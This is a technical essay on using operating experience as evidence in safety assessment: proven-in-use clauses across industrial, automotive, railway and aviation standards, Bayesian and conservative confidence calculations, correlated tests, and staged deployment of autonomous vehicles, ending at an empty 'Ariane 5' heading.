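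The data must come from equipment in a similar application and environment, and must be collected according to a published standard such as ISO 14224. The clause, quoted by the consultancy exida, also requires engineers to estimate both the average failure rate and its uncertainty, using expert judgement and extra tests where necessary. According to PTQ, designers must then improve the system until they are more than 90% confident that it meets its target. The clause doesn't specify a number of hours, but if the record contains no failures, 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than λ requires 2.3/λ hours of operation.

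A good record under Route 2H is little evidence about systematic failures. A relay could run for ten million hours without a dangerous failure in circuits well within its rating, but if a designer used it in a circuit with twice the rated current, the contacts would be liable to weld in every copy of that circuit. The second relay wouldn't help much, because it carries the same current. Similarly, the emergency stop's camera and processor could pass Route 2H because their chips have an excellent record, even if the network running on them misses anyone in a reflective jacket.

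### Systematic failures and Route 2S

The usual way to deal with systematic failures is Route 1S, which means developing the component as the standard prescribes. Route 2S is for a component that was developed differently but has a long operating record. According to Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, Route 2S is open to both hardware and software. The conditions for using it are in clause 7.4.10 of Part 2.

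Omron summarises the equivalent conditions from an earlier edition. The claimed failure rates need a sufficient statistical basis, and the supplier needs an adequate system for collecting failure data. The assessor has to weigh the evidence against the component's complexity, its novelty, its contribution to risk reduction and the consequences of its failure. The claim covers only the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements, so a long record as a thermometer doesn't make a device proven in use as an alarm.

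If the new operating environment differs from the old one, clause 7.4.10.3 requires an analysis of the impact. Analog Devices notes that the standard gives no guidance on which differences matter, and suggests a different temperature range or spread of inputs, a faster clock, or a power supply whose voltage rises more quickly.

A careful supplier can find Route 2S harder to satisfy than Route 1S. In Ladkin's invented example, a sensor maker fixes a fault that made its sensor fail every fortnight, then sells 100 sensors with the new software and collects half a million hours without a failure. That is enough for SIL 1 at 95% confidence, if we take the upper end of the band. A customer then asks for SIL 2, which needs 3 million hours, so the maker has to tell the customer to come back in two or three years. The customer goes instead to a competitor who keeps far fewer logs but has completed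 the required development steps. The assessor approves the competitor's sensor, correctly, because the standard does not require that supplier to show a failure rate for its software.

Ladkin leaves open which supplier did the right thing, but the outcome follows from how the standard treats systematic failures. The introduction to IEC's 2025 draft of Part 3 states that their probability "cannot in general be quantified", but that a supplier who meets all the requirements may still claim the target failure rate. A supplier on Route 2S therefore has to produce a failure rate that a supplier on Route 1S can assume.

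### The hours in annex D

The number comes from the table in annex D of Part 7, which requires ten times as many hours as it takes for 3/T to fall to each SIL limit. A continuous SIL 2 function needs 30 million hours without a failure for 95% confidence, or 46 million for 99%.

According to Analog Devices, the factor of ten may just be a precaution, or it may reflect an assumption that one component gets only a tenth of the function's allowance. If the table already includes the tenth, an assessor who also applies Aschenbrenner's one-tenth rule is counting the same allowance twice. An engineer who has calculated that a function needs a failure rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the SIL 2 band, could also argue for using that figure, which would reduce the requirement from 30 million hours to 5.7 million.

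For functions that seldom act, the annex assumes one demand a year, which is the highest frequency that still counts as low demand. It rounds a year to 10,000 hours, so 30 million hours become 3,000 demands. (Analog Devices prints 30,000, which is a slip.)

The formula allows for failures in the record, but some people won't accept any systematic failure and want the supplier to fix the cause and restart the count. Analog Devices sees many problems with this approach, including the difficulty of deciding whether a field failure was systematic.

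### Software that already exists

For existing software, clause 7.4.2.12 in Part 3 of the 2010 edition offers three routes. Route 2S allows suppliers to claim that software is proven in use, but for the conditions it refers them to clause 7.4.10 of Part 2, which excludes software.

In 2016, the IEC published a technical specification, IEC TS 61508-3-1, to replace that text. The IEC issues technical specifications when a subject is still developing or when its members can't yet agree on a full standard. This one allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The software must have a description that covers its previous use and meets the standard's rules for a software requirements specification. According to the specification's notes, hidden internal states can make the software behave differently even when the recorded conditions recur exactly, and a proven-in-use claim could be difficult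 for software that takes analogue data or a clock signal as input.

A trained network would have trouble meeting these conditions even before anyone counted its operating hours, because nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a person and a camera image is a digitised analogue signal. Developers would still have a reason to want this route. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) compare five ways of fitting a trained component into the functional safety standards. Proven in use is the only one they mark as providing assurance of both the component's development process and its output.

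### An operating system with 100 million hours

Ladkin and Littlewood's client wants to use an operating system in a continuous SIL 3 function. If T is the 10⁸ failure-free hours, 3/T gives an upper bound on the system's failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, less than a third of the SIL 3 limit.

The client's roughly 10⁸ hours are about three times the 3 × 10⁷ that Ladkin and Littlewood's table requires for SIL 3, but only about a third of the 3 × 10⁸ that Annex D requires. No number of hours would support the claim under the 2016 specification, because it stops at SIL 2.

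If the assessor accepts the recorded operating hours, the client must still show that future use will match past use. Because a whole run counts as one input, this requires a complete log of every run. The entries will probably carry clock times, which never recur, so someone must convert them to relative times before comparing past and future use. Ladkin and Littlewood don't say how to do this. Even a perfect log would contain only a tiny part of all possible input sequences.

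A small difference between past and future use can be enough to invalidate the estimate. Some critical software has a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. In this mode, its output is useful to a technician but usually wrong for the safety function. The supplier leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history, which seems sensible, and may never tell the client about the combination. If the combination occasionally occurs in the client's plant, the software will occasionally fail, even though the plant's inputs are otherwise identical to those in the operating history.

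The operating system may also fail to start each run in the same state. Ladkin and Littlewood retell a story about Linux, whose kernel deliberately leaves some memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents as a seed for random numbers. Somebody added code to clear that memory, and the random number generator stopped working properly. When the memory is left uncleared, data from one run carries over into the next, so the runs are not independent trials.

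The client would do better with a narrower claim. If the safety function relies only on a module that resets itself at fixed points, each cycle between resets can count as one trial, and the client has far less input to compare. The client would first have to show that the rest of the operating system can't interfere with that module, which requires knowledge of the design. Ladkin and Littlewood think statistical evaluation and design knowledge are each rarely enough alone. They believe demonstrating a failure rate for safety software should be routine, but know of very few cases where anyone has done it adequately.

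### The dispute over annex D

Ladkin hears from assessors that a sizeable number of developers just "put in the numbers" and conclude that their software is good for SIL 2, 3 or 4. Ladkin and Littlewood partly blame annex D, which they find misleading in places. Its methods are meant only for people competent in statistical analysis, but it covers less than a basic course would. Ladkin also objects to Part 3 of the 2010 edition, which requires only "sufficiently similar" use. In the sensor example, an assessor could accept the new plant as sufficiently similar because its conditions were within the sensor's specification.

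Schäbe and Braband have nearly the opposite complaint. They think that starting from elementary models, such as drawing balls from an urn, has led to needlessly restrictive requirements, and they cite Ladkin and Littlewood's paper as an example. They say the Poisson assumptions need only be plausible and hold approximately, and that committees should set only minimum requirements.

The disagreement between "identical" and "similar" is partly about how much new inputs can add to the failure probability, which neither side calculates. If a share q of future inputs falls outside the old operational profile and the rest follow it, the new inputs can add at most q. They add the full amount if every one of them causes a failure, as with the maintenance mode. If the unlucky combination arrives in one operating hour in a million, the software fails at 10⁻⁶ per hour from that input alone, which is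 ten times the SIL 3 limit but only a tenth of the SIL 1 limit. So the profiles needn't match exactly, but without other evidence about the new inputs, the share outside the old profile has to be about as low as the target failure rate. An engineer might be able to show this for SIL 1, but for SIL 3 "similar" comes very close to "identical".

### The third edition

Revision began on the software side. In a message that Loebl quotes, Ladkin reports that the German national committee finished a proposal of about three pages on 4 July 2013. The committee tried to state explicitly the conditions under which engineers can predict future failures from past ones, and its next task was annex D. The members expected a new edition of Part 3 in 2016, but the technical specification appeared that year instead.

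The IEC released a committee draft of the third edition of IEC 61508 around the start of October 2022. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, predicted that a fair amount of it would make some people "very unhappy". The Albanian standards body, DPS, dates the final text of Part 7 to 4 June 2026 on its page *IEC 61508-7 ED3*. Voting closed on 13 November 2026. The edition isn't out yet, and the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?* gives early 2027 as the release date.

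The largest change for proven-in-use claims is in Part 3. According to Genorma's catalogue entry, *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, the new edition includes the requirements of the 2016 specification and extends them to systematic capability 3 and 4, which correspond to SIL 3 and SIL 4. The operating system's supplier could then at least make a proven-in-use claim, which the 2016 specification ruled out.

Genorma's *IEC 61508-7 ED3* lists a revised annex D in Part 7, with new wording, explanations and examples. The contents page of IEC's 2025 draft suggests that the committee listened to the critics. It has a section on the conditions an operating history must meet to be an effective guide to future use, and another on difficulties with statistical models of software. The annex keeps the tables of failure-free hours and demands, and it is still guidance rather than requirements. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3*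 doesn't include proven in use among the significant changes to Part 2.

### Prior use in process plants

IEC 61511 applies to process industries, such as refineries and chemical works. Its version of the claim is called prior use and is mainly for plant operators who already know a device well. The amended edition (IEC, 2017) has one clause for devices in general and a further one for devices with a fixed program language, where users can change settings but can't write their own programs. A typical example is a pressure transmitter with an adjustable range.

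The 61508 Association, a British industry group, sets out the minimum evidence for both prior use and proven in use. 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) includes no threshold of hours and no confidence level, and most of the list is about record-keeping:

- a formal system for collecting reliability data that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, with proof that somebody regularly updates and reviews it
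- a way of assessing from those data whether the device suits the intended use
- recorded hours in use, and evidence that the application is clearly comparable
- evidence of how the manufacturer manages quality and controls changes to the product
- a record of revisions to the device's internal software.

The user remains responsible even if a supplier does the assessment. The association calls the requirements very demanding and warns users to read the clauses closely before choosing this route. The route is attractive because it seems to save work. Users may also choose it to justify equipment already in the plant, or because they have found no assessed device to buy.

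The revision record is easy to overlook. If a manufacturer ships new internal software under the same model number, a plant with twenty years of good experience with that model may have only a few months of experience with the version it is now buying.

### Road vehicles and the 70% level

Clause 14 of ISO 26262-8 lets a manufacturer use a component's service record to justify reusing it in a new vehicle. Its calculation covers random and systematic failures together, whereas IEC 61508, according to Analog Devices, uses the same mathematics to show that systematic failures are rare enough.

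The clause specifies 70% confidence. For a record without failures, the required time is ln(1/0.3)/λ, or about 1.2/λ, where λ is the target failure rate. We can compare the levels by calculating how often a component with twice the target failure rate would pass by producing a failure-free record of the required length.

| Confidence | Where it appears | Failure-free hours needed | Chance that a component exactly at the target rate passes | Chance at twice the target rate |
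|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | ISO 26262 | 1.2/λ | 30% | 9% |
| 90% | IEC 61508, Route 2H | 2.3/λ | 10% | 1% |
| 95% | IEC 61508, annex D | 3.0/λ | 5% | 0.25% |
| 99% | IEC 61508, annex D | 4.6/λ | 1% | 0.01% |

Seen another way, a record that just satisfies ISO 26262 supports only 2.5 times the target rate at 95% confidence.

For ASIL D, the target in clause 14 is 10⁻⁹ relevant failures per hour, so a manufacturer needs 1.2 × 10⁹ hours without such a failure to meet it at 70% confidence. If each car runs for an hour a day, 3.3 million cars would accumulate those hours in a year. Reaching 95% confidence in the same time would take 8.2 million cars. A single failure raises the requirement at 70% confidence to 2.4 × 10⁹ hours.

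The automotive rule isn't lenient despite its low confidence level, because its target is so strict. ASIL D requires four times as many hours as annex D does for SIL 3 at 95% confidence, and two fifths as many as annex D does for SIL 4. A carmaker with a popular model can accumulate that many hours, but a maker of factory equipment with a thousand units in the field would need 137 years.

### Railways and aircraft

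The 2003 edition of the railway standard EN 50129 is much less demanding. For both SIL 3 and SIL 4, it recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience with different equipment, along with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes. Schäbe and Braband note that the standard gives no further explanation.

A million hours without a failure can't statistically demonstrate SIL 3 or SIL 4. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which satisfies only SIL 1 by IEC 61508's limits and is 300 times the limit for SIL 4. The confidence that the rate is below the SIL 3 limit is 1 − exp(−10⁶ × 10⁻⁷), or about 10%, and for SIL 4 it is about 1%. The recommendation makes more sense as a check that the equipment is mature, used alongside the supplier's other safety evidence.

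In civil aviation, DO-178C lets an applicant offer product service history as an alternative way to meet some of its software objectives. DO-254, the corresponding standard for airborne electronic hardware, has a similar provision for service experience. Neither standard sets a number of hours or a confidence level, which fits the DO-178C committee's distrust of calculated software failure rates. The applicant has to persuade the certification authority that the earlier use was relevant, that the product stayed stable during it, and that operators reported problems reliably. Service history usually earns credit for part of the work, and the applicant has to cover the rest with tests, reviews or analysis.

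## Combining operating experience with other evidence

When an aviation authority gives credit for service history, someone must still judge how strongly the history, tests and reviews together support a claim. Bayesian statistics turns that judgement into a calculation. If the other evidence already makes a low failure rate likely, the same claim requires less failure-free operation. The reduction can be large, but it depends on probabilities that the assessor must choose before seeing the field record.

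### Bayes' theorem

Suppose design reviews and laboratory tests have convinced an assessor that the network in the emergency stop misses either one person in 10,000 or one in 1,000. Before seeing the field record, the assessor gives the first rate a probability of 80% and the second 20%. These are called prior probabilities. The record then shows 3,000 approaches without a miss. By Bayes' theorem, the new (posterior) probability of each rate is proportional to its prior probability times the chance of such a record if that rate were the true one.

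| Miss probability | Prior | Chance of 3,000 approaches without a miss | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 80% | 0.741 | 0.593 | 98% |
| 10⁻³ | 20% | 0.050 | 0.010 | 2% |

A real assessor would consider a continuous range of miss probabilities, with a prior density f(x) over them. The sums then become integrals, and the posterior confidence that the miss probability X is at most p, after n approaches without a miss, is

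Pr(X ≤ p | n) = ∫₀ᵖ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ f(x) dx.

Choosing f is difficult. One assessor who knows nothing about the network might give equal weight to every miss probability between 0 and 1. Another might give equal weight to each tenfold range between 10⁻⁸ and 1, which seems just as reasonable for a quantity that could be very small. After the same 3,000 approaches without a miss, the first assessor is 26% confident that the network misses fewer than one person in 10,000, and the second is 91% confident. More data would eventually bring their confidence levels together, but 3,000 approaches without a miss hardly distinguish a miss probability of 10⁻⁵ from one of 10⁻⁷, so each assessor's confidence still depends heavily on the prior.

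Analysts often pick a prior because it is plausible or makes the mathematics easy. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) warns that this adds unjustified assumptions. These assumptions may do no harm when there are plenty of failures to learn from, but safety assessors usually have few or none.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

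In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor has to specify much less than a complete prior. The method grew partly out of the licensing of Sizewell B, whose protection system originally had to achieve a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence, and the requirement became 10⁻³. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), some of the reasoning seemed to be that people who were reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴ could safely treat the claim of 10⁻³ as true.

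They worked out when that is legitimate. If an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y, the worst case consistent with this belief is that it equals y with probability 1 − x and equals 1 otherwise. The chance that the next demand fails is then at most

y(1 − x) + x.

If y is 10⁻⁴, the expert would need to be 99.91% confident in it for the probability of failure to be as low as 10⁻³. That is a very high level of confidence, but even a few demands without a failure help greatly, because a single success rules out a system that always fails. An expert who is 99% confident of 5 × 10⁻⁴ has to allow for a failure probability of about 1% at first, but only 0.057% after 50 demands without a failure.

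The version of CBI that suits a SIL claim looks for the lowest justifiable confidence in a limit p. The assessor states one belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure probability is at most 10⁻⁴. Call the confidence θ and the level ε. Very many priors fit this belief, and CBI reports the result from the least favourable of them:

minimise Pr(X ≤ p | n demands without failure), subject to Pr(X ≤ ε) = θ.

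When p is higher than ε, we can find the answer by moving probability around:

- The share θ has to stay at or below ε. A clean record counts most in favour of the lowest failure probabilities, so the worst place for this share is at ε itself.
- The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and p would support the claim, so in the worst case all of it lies above p.
- A clean record quickly rules out high failure probabilities, so the worst place for the remainder is only just above p.

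The least favourable prior therefore has just two points, and the posterior confidence is

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

The worked example above is the case θ = 80%, ε = 10⁻⁴ and p = 10⁻³. It allowed the network only two possible miss probabilities, which is the worst case. So an assessor who can say only "I'm 80% confident of 10⁻⁴" can claim at least 98% confidence in 10⁻³ after 3,000 clean approaches.

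To reach a posterior confidence c, the number of clean demands must be about

n = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε).

| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁴ | Clean approaches needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻³ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary confidence bound requires 2,995 approaches. With these figures, an assessor whose prior confidence is above about 56% needs fewer approaches than that, and one with lower confidence needs more. In the last row, the assessor needs none because they were already 95% confident of a stronger claim.

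This assessor could not claim a rate of 10⁻⁵ after any number of failure-free approaches, because the stated belief is also consistent with a prior that puts no probability below 10⁻⁴. An assessor who has evidence for a lower rate must state that belief separately.

CBI is also conservative only for the measure its prior was chosen for. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the worst prior for confidence in a limit is different from the worst prior for the average failure probability, and that using one in place of the other gives results that are too optimistic. A cautious prior does not make up for poor records either. Salako and Muhammad (2026) find in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that conclusions from coarse failure data can be dangerously optimistic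 even when the assessor tries to use the data conservatively.

### Fatality-free miles

The 2019 and 2020 studies apply CBI to driverless cars. Zhao and colleagues treat each mile as a trial with the same small probability of a fatal accident, independent of other miles. For human drivers in the United States, that probability was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ in 2013. They suppose that a company aims for cars a hundred times safer, at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. They also suppose that no car can do better than 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or an engine can always fail on a motorway.

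A constant probability is a strong assumption for cars that receive updates during testing. Zhao and colleagues defend it as a first approximation because a car may have a separate safety subsystem that uses no machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. This subsystem might keep the overall accident rate steady while the learned parts change.

An earlier RAND Corporation study found that a company without prior evidence needs 275 million fatality-free miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars are as safe as human drivers. Under CBI, the requirement falls to 69 million miles if an assessor is already 90% confident that the company has met its goal, but rises to 476 million if the assessor is only 10% confident.

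The saving of 206 million miles therefore depends on being 90% sure, before any road testing, that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with how many similar systems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. They also say that more investigation is needed into how to support beliefs as strong as these cars would need.

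The safety subsystem is the most promising source of evidence, because it is simple conventional software that engineers can verify. But its success rate depends on which dangerous situations the learned parts create, so an assessor can't simply carry over a figure from another car. For the learned parts, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions generalisation bounds, which are mathematical limits on how often a trained network will err on new inputs. Such a bound would have to be very tight to support a claim near 10⁻¹⁰.

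Disengagements, when a human safety driver takes over from the car, are another possible source of evidence and are far more common than fatal accidents. Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of disengagement data from Waymo, a driverless-car company, and found the forecasts useful for planning tests. The 2020 paper argues against using the trend directly as evidence of safety. As a car improves, its safety driver may pay less attention and miss a larger share of the situations that call for a takeover. If an update makes the car less safe, a forecast from the earlier trend also won't reflect the change until failures start to appear.

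### After a fatality

Suppose a company has its 69 million fatality-free miles and one of its cars then kills somebody. The company attributes the death to bad luck, keeps its 90% prior and asks to continue testing. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, it would need a total of about 1.56 billion miles with only that one fatality, or 1.49 billion more. The mileage required under the ordinary confidence bound rises much less, from 275 million to 435 million.

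The fatality has such a large effect on the CBI result because it changes the least favourable prior. The worst place for the 90% is now the lowest possible rate, 10⁻¹⁵. A car that safe would almost never have killed anyone, so the death is strong evidence against that rate. The result now depends heavily on this floor, which was irrelevant while there were no fatalities. If the floor were 10⁻¹², the total would be about 920 million miles, a difference of over 600 million. This dependence is a little uncomfortable because nobody can measure the floor.

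When there have been many fatalities, the prior increases the mileage needed to support a claim. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a company wants to claim after 43 deaths that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. It would need 6.4 billion miles if all rates were given equal weight, and 78.9 billion with CBI and the 90% prior. They consider the extra miles justified for public safety. An assessor might reasonably answer that the original belief needs revising after 43 deaths.

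### Software that may have no faults

Assessors of simple systems can also use another kind of prior, the probability that the software contains no dangerous faults and so has a failure probability of exactly zero. An assessor who is 90% confident of this can set ε to zero in the formula above. About 750 clean demands then give 95% confidence that the failure probability is no higher than 10⁻³, and 75,000 give the same confidence for 10⁻⁵. The claims can keep getting stronger as long as the record stays clean.

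Confidence that a system has no faults also supports predictions about long periods of service. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand will almost certainly fail within a million demands, but a system with a 90% chance of having no faults has at least a 90% chance of never failing.

Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to justify some confidence that a system has no faults than a belief that its failure probability is very low. Given a simple design and a formal proof of correctness, someone might conclude that the developers may have got it completely right. It is much harder to argue that a system is too complex to be free of faults but will hardly ever fail.

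A reactor protection system can be simple enough for the first argument, but a learned component is not, so its assessor has to make the harder one. The emergency stop's network has no complete specification, so nobody could prove it correct, and its developers expect it to miss a person sometimes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, similarly rule out fault-freeness for the software in driverless cars because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

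### Tests that succeed or fail together

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent. In the factory, though, the same six people may walk past the same camera under the same lamps every day. A network that detects them once will probably detect them every time, even if it would fail to detect a stranger.

Salako and Zhao allow for dependence between tests with a model that has two unknowns: x, the probability that a test fails, and λ, the probability that a test fails if the previous one did. Tests are independent if λ equals x, and failures cluster if λ is higher. In the extreme case, λ is 1 and the first test's result determines all the others. The probability of seeing no failures is then 1 − x, however many tests are run.

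In one example, a program passes all 100,000 tests. A program that fails each test independently with probability 10⁻⁵ has a 37% chance of producing this record. A program that has a 0.1 probability of failing every test, and otherwise passes them all, has a 90% chance, so the much worse program is more likely to produce the record. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% upper limit on the failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor allows a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, the limit rises to 0.1, about two thousand times higher.

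Further clean tests eventually lower the assessor's confidence. It rises at first, because the record rules out mediocre programs with independent failures. Then it falls, because the good program becomes less and less likely to have passed so many tests, while the all-or-nothing program's chance of passing them stays the same. This fall is reasonable because a very long clean record can have causes unrelated to reliability, such as a test generator that never produces the difficult inputs or a checking procedure that overlooks failures.

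The decline in confidence does not occur if the program may be fault-free, since a fault-free program would also produce a clean record of any length. For example, if an assessor is 70% confident that there are no faults and gives positive correlation a 1% probability, confidence in 10⁻⁴ levels off at 98.6%, and only other evidence can supply the remaining 1.4%.

Oddly, a failure can help with a learned component. One failure among many successes rules out a program that either always succeeds or always fails, and confidence can then approach certainty. This takes far more testing than a clean record would under independence, and each additional failure adds a lot more. The factory would do better to vary the people, clothing and lighting, and to document the variety, so that the assessor has grounds for dismissing the correlation.

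### Deployment in stages

Even 69 million miles is a long way to drive before approval, and the cars would have to drive it among the public. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose a smaller claim. The operator shows that there will probably be no mishap in the next limited period, rather than that the accident rate is low enough for the whole life of a vehicle. If that period passes without a mishap, the longer record supports a further period, possibly with more vehicles.

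Let P be the prior probability that the system has no dangerous faults, and suppose that it has completed T demands without a mishap. CBI finds the lowest probability that it will complete another kT:

minimise over q: [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^((k+1)T)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T].

Here q is the probability of failure if there are faults. For large T, the answer depends only on P and k. Bishop and colleagues call kT the confidence horizon and calculate the prior confidence it requires.

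| Length of next period, relative to past operation | Prior confidence in no faults, for 95% confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|
| 100 times | 95% |
| 5 times | 92% |
| Equal | 82% |
| One fifth | 50% |
| One twenty-fifth | 7% |

Littlewood and Strigini's ignorant assessor, who gave all failure rates equal weight, could expect only a 50% chance of another failure-free run of the same length. Prior confidence of 82% that the system has no faults raises that chance to 95%. Bishop and colleagues say their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air", and the top row shows this limit. For a period a hundred times as long as the record, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior.

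The horizon is an amount of operation, so a growing fleet reaches it sooner. With k = 5, if a fleet of constant size has operated safely for one year, we can expect five more safe years. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, and the fleet reaches the horizon after another √6 − 1, or about 1.45, years.

One example is a fleet for a controlled site such as a mine. Five vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap, which supports another 600 vehicle-months of operation. If production then starts at ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use these up in about ten months. Producing only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above 15 months. An operator can thus choose a growth rate that leaves enough time to react.

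For cars on public roads, Bishop and colleagues replace the claim of fault-freeness, which they don't expect anyone to make, with a low bound on the accident rate. This makes little difference over short distances. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ per kilometre and accepts a 10% chance of a mishap in each stage, which gives k = 3. Each car drives 10,000 km a month, with one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. These 13 vehicle-months support another 39, enough for nine cars to continue for 4.3 months.

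### The risk in the first stage

On the first day there is no past operation, so the confidence horizon is zero and assurance for the first month depends entirely on the prior. The assessor in the example is 80% confident in the bound and has said nothing about the other 20%. In the worst case, the chance of a mishap in the first month is about 20%, twice what the scheme accepts for later stages. Lowering that chance to 10% would require 90% prior confidence.

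That worst case assumes that a bad car has a mishap almost at once, which is too pessimistic if the car has already done well on a test track. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) therefore add a second, weaker limit that the assessor trusts even if the main claim is wrong. If the assessor is 99% confident of 10⁻⁹ per demand, and sure that the figure is no worse than 10⁻³, the chance of an accident on the next demand is at most

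0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵.

This is ten thousand times the claimed figure, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Proving an even lower rate with the same confidence would make no practical difference. Strengthening the second limit would help more. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of 90% confidence in 10⁻⁷ with a 10% chance that the true figure is 10⁻², for a total risk of about 10⁻³. If separate evidence showed that the true figure could be no worse than 10⁻⁴, the total would fall to about 10⁻⁵.

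Serious faults have remained in space systems even after expensive verification. The early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

Safe operation reduces the worst-case risk, but people are exposed to that risk in the meantime. Bishop and colleagues calculate that, with 80% confidence that the chance of an accident per demand is at most 10⁻⁵ and no second limit on that chance, the worst-case chance of an accident on the next demand falls to 10⁻⁴ after 1,000 accident-free demands. The worst-case chance of at least one accident during those 1,000 demands is about 21%.

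If a design is bad, starting with a small fleet means that the first accident will probably happen while few vehicles are in use, and the operator can then stop the rest. It doesn't make the design any less likely to cause a first accident eventually.

### Whether staging escapes the circle

Bishop and colleagues consider gradual deployment inevitable, according to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025), because safety claims made in advance have a non-negligible chance of being wrong. An operator needs a field record to justify deployment and deployment to get a field record, but their scheme avoids this circularity because each stage relies on operation that has already happened. The first stage still needs evidence from other sources, and for road cars, later stages need more.

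In the road example, the least favourable prior allows the accident rate to be exactly 10⁻⁸ per kilometre, however long the record. At that rate, the chance of an accident reaches 10% after about 10.5 million kilometres, so the horizon can never exceed that distance. A fleet of 88 cars, each driving 10,000 km a month, would cover it in about a year. Bishop and colleagues suggest that manufacturers keep improving the prior through simulation and verification while the cars are on the road, but they leave open how much it can be improved.

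The published scheme also leaves a gap in the middle of a road car's operating history. One mishap removes all confidence in the car under this scheme. That is sensible early on, when a mishap would be alarming, but a car that meets a target of 10⁻⁸ mishaps per kilometre still has an even chance of a mishap within 70 million kilometres. Ordinary statistics can be used only after several hundred million kilometres. Bishop and colleagues list the period in between as future work.

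The prospects are better for vehicles on a controlled site, where a simple safety monitor might have no faults. In the mine example, the operator reaches 95% confidence for the fleet's entire remaining life quite early, provided the vehicles and their use don't change.

The factory can keep its existing light curtain, a row of beams that stops the robot when somebody interrupts one, and run the network alongside it without relying on it, an option that isn't available on a public road. Engineers could then count the network's misses without putting anyone at risk, and they would no longer have to trust the prior in the first stage. They would still have to check that people approach the robot in the same way after the curtain is removed.

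## Carrying a record over to changed systems and conditions

Once the factory removes its light curtain, people may approach the robot faster, or from directions the curtain used to block. The network's record from the months with the curtain was therefore collected under somewhat different use. Nearly all the calculations so far treat past and future operation as samples of the same random process. An assessor who wants to rely on an old record therefore has to check whether the component or its operational profile has changed, since either can change without the other.

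### The same network, more reflective jackets

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence*, divide demands into types. If type i makes up a share tᵢ of all demands and the component fails on it with probability qᵢ, the overall failure probability is

p = Σ tᵢqᵢ.

The qᵢ depend on the component, and the tᵢ depend on where it works. Suppose the network in the emergency stop misses one in 100,000 people wearing ordinary clothing but one in 100 wearing reflective jackets. Few people wear these jackets until a new site rule requires them for maintenance staff, who make half of all approaches.

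| | Approaches in jackets | Overall miss probability | Average time between misses, at ten approaches an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,000 hours |
| After the rule | 50% | 5 × 10⁻³ | 20 hours |

The miss probability rises 250-fold although the network is unchanged. The old record would probably not have revealed this risk, because 3,000 approaches under the old mix have a 94% chance of containing no miss. A record of 3,000 approaches without a miss correctly puts the overall miss probability below 10⁻³ for the old mix. But only about three of those approaches involved a person in a jacket, and detecting all three shows, with 95% confidence, only that the network misses fewer than 63% of people in jackets.

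The record would be more useful if the log recorded each situation separately. Salako and Muhammad describe such a log for a car's safety monitor, where each entry has a software version and an operational slice, such as dry daytime city driving at 10 to 15 metres per second. An engineer with a failure rate for each slice can put the new shares into the formula. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that testers can also present difficult cases more often than they occur in service, then weight the results by the real frequencies.

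Zhao cites GPT-4o, a language model that scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Weighting these scores gives an expected accuracy of about 87% for a user who draws nine in ten questions from the easier set, and about 59% for a user with the opposite mix.

It is hard to know how finely to divide the situations. Zhao also cites an experiment in which reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning shifted one older language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Anyone who had logged those prompts as a single type of demand would have missed the difference. The category "reflective jacket" might similarly hide a large difference in how the emergency stop responds to yellow and orange jackets, and nobody can look inside the network to find out.

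### Ariane 5

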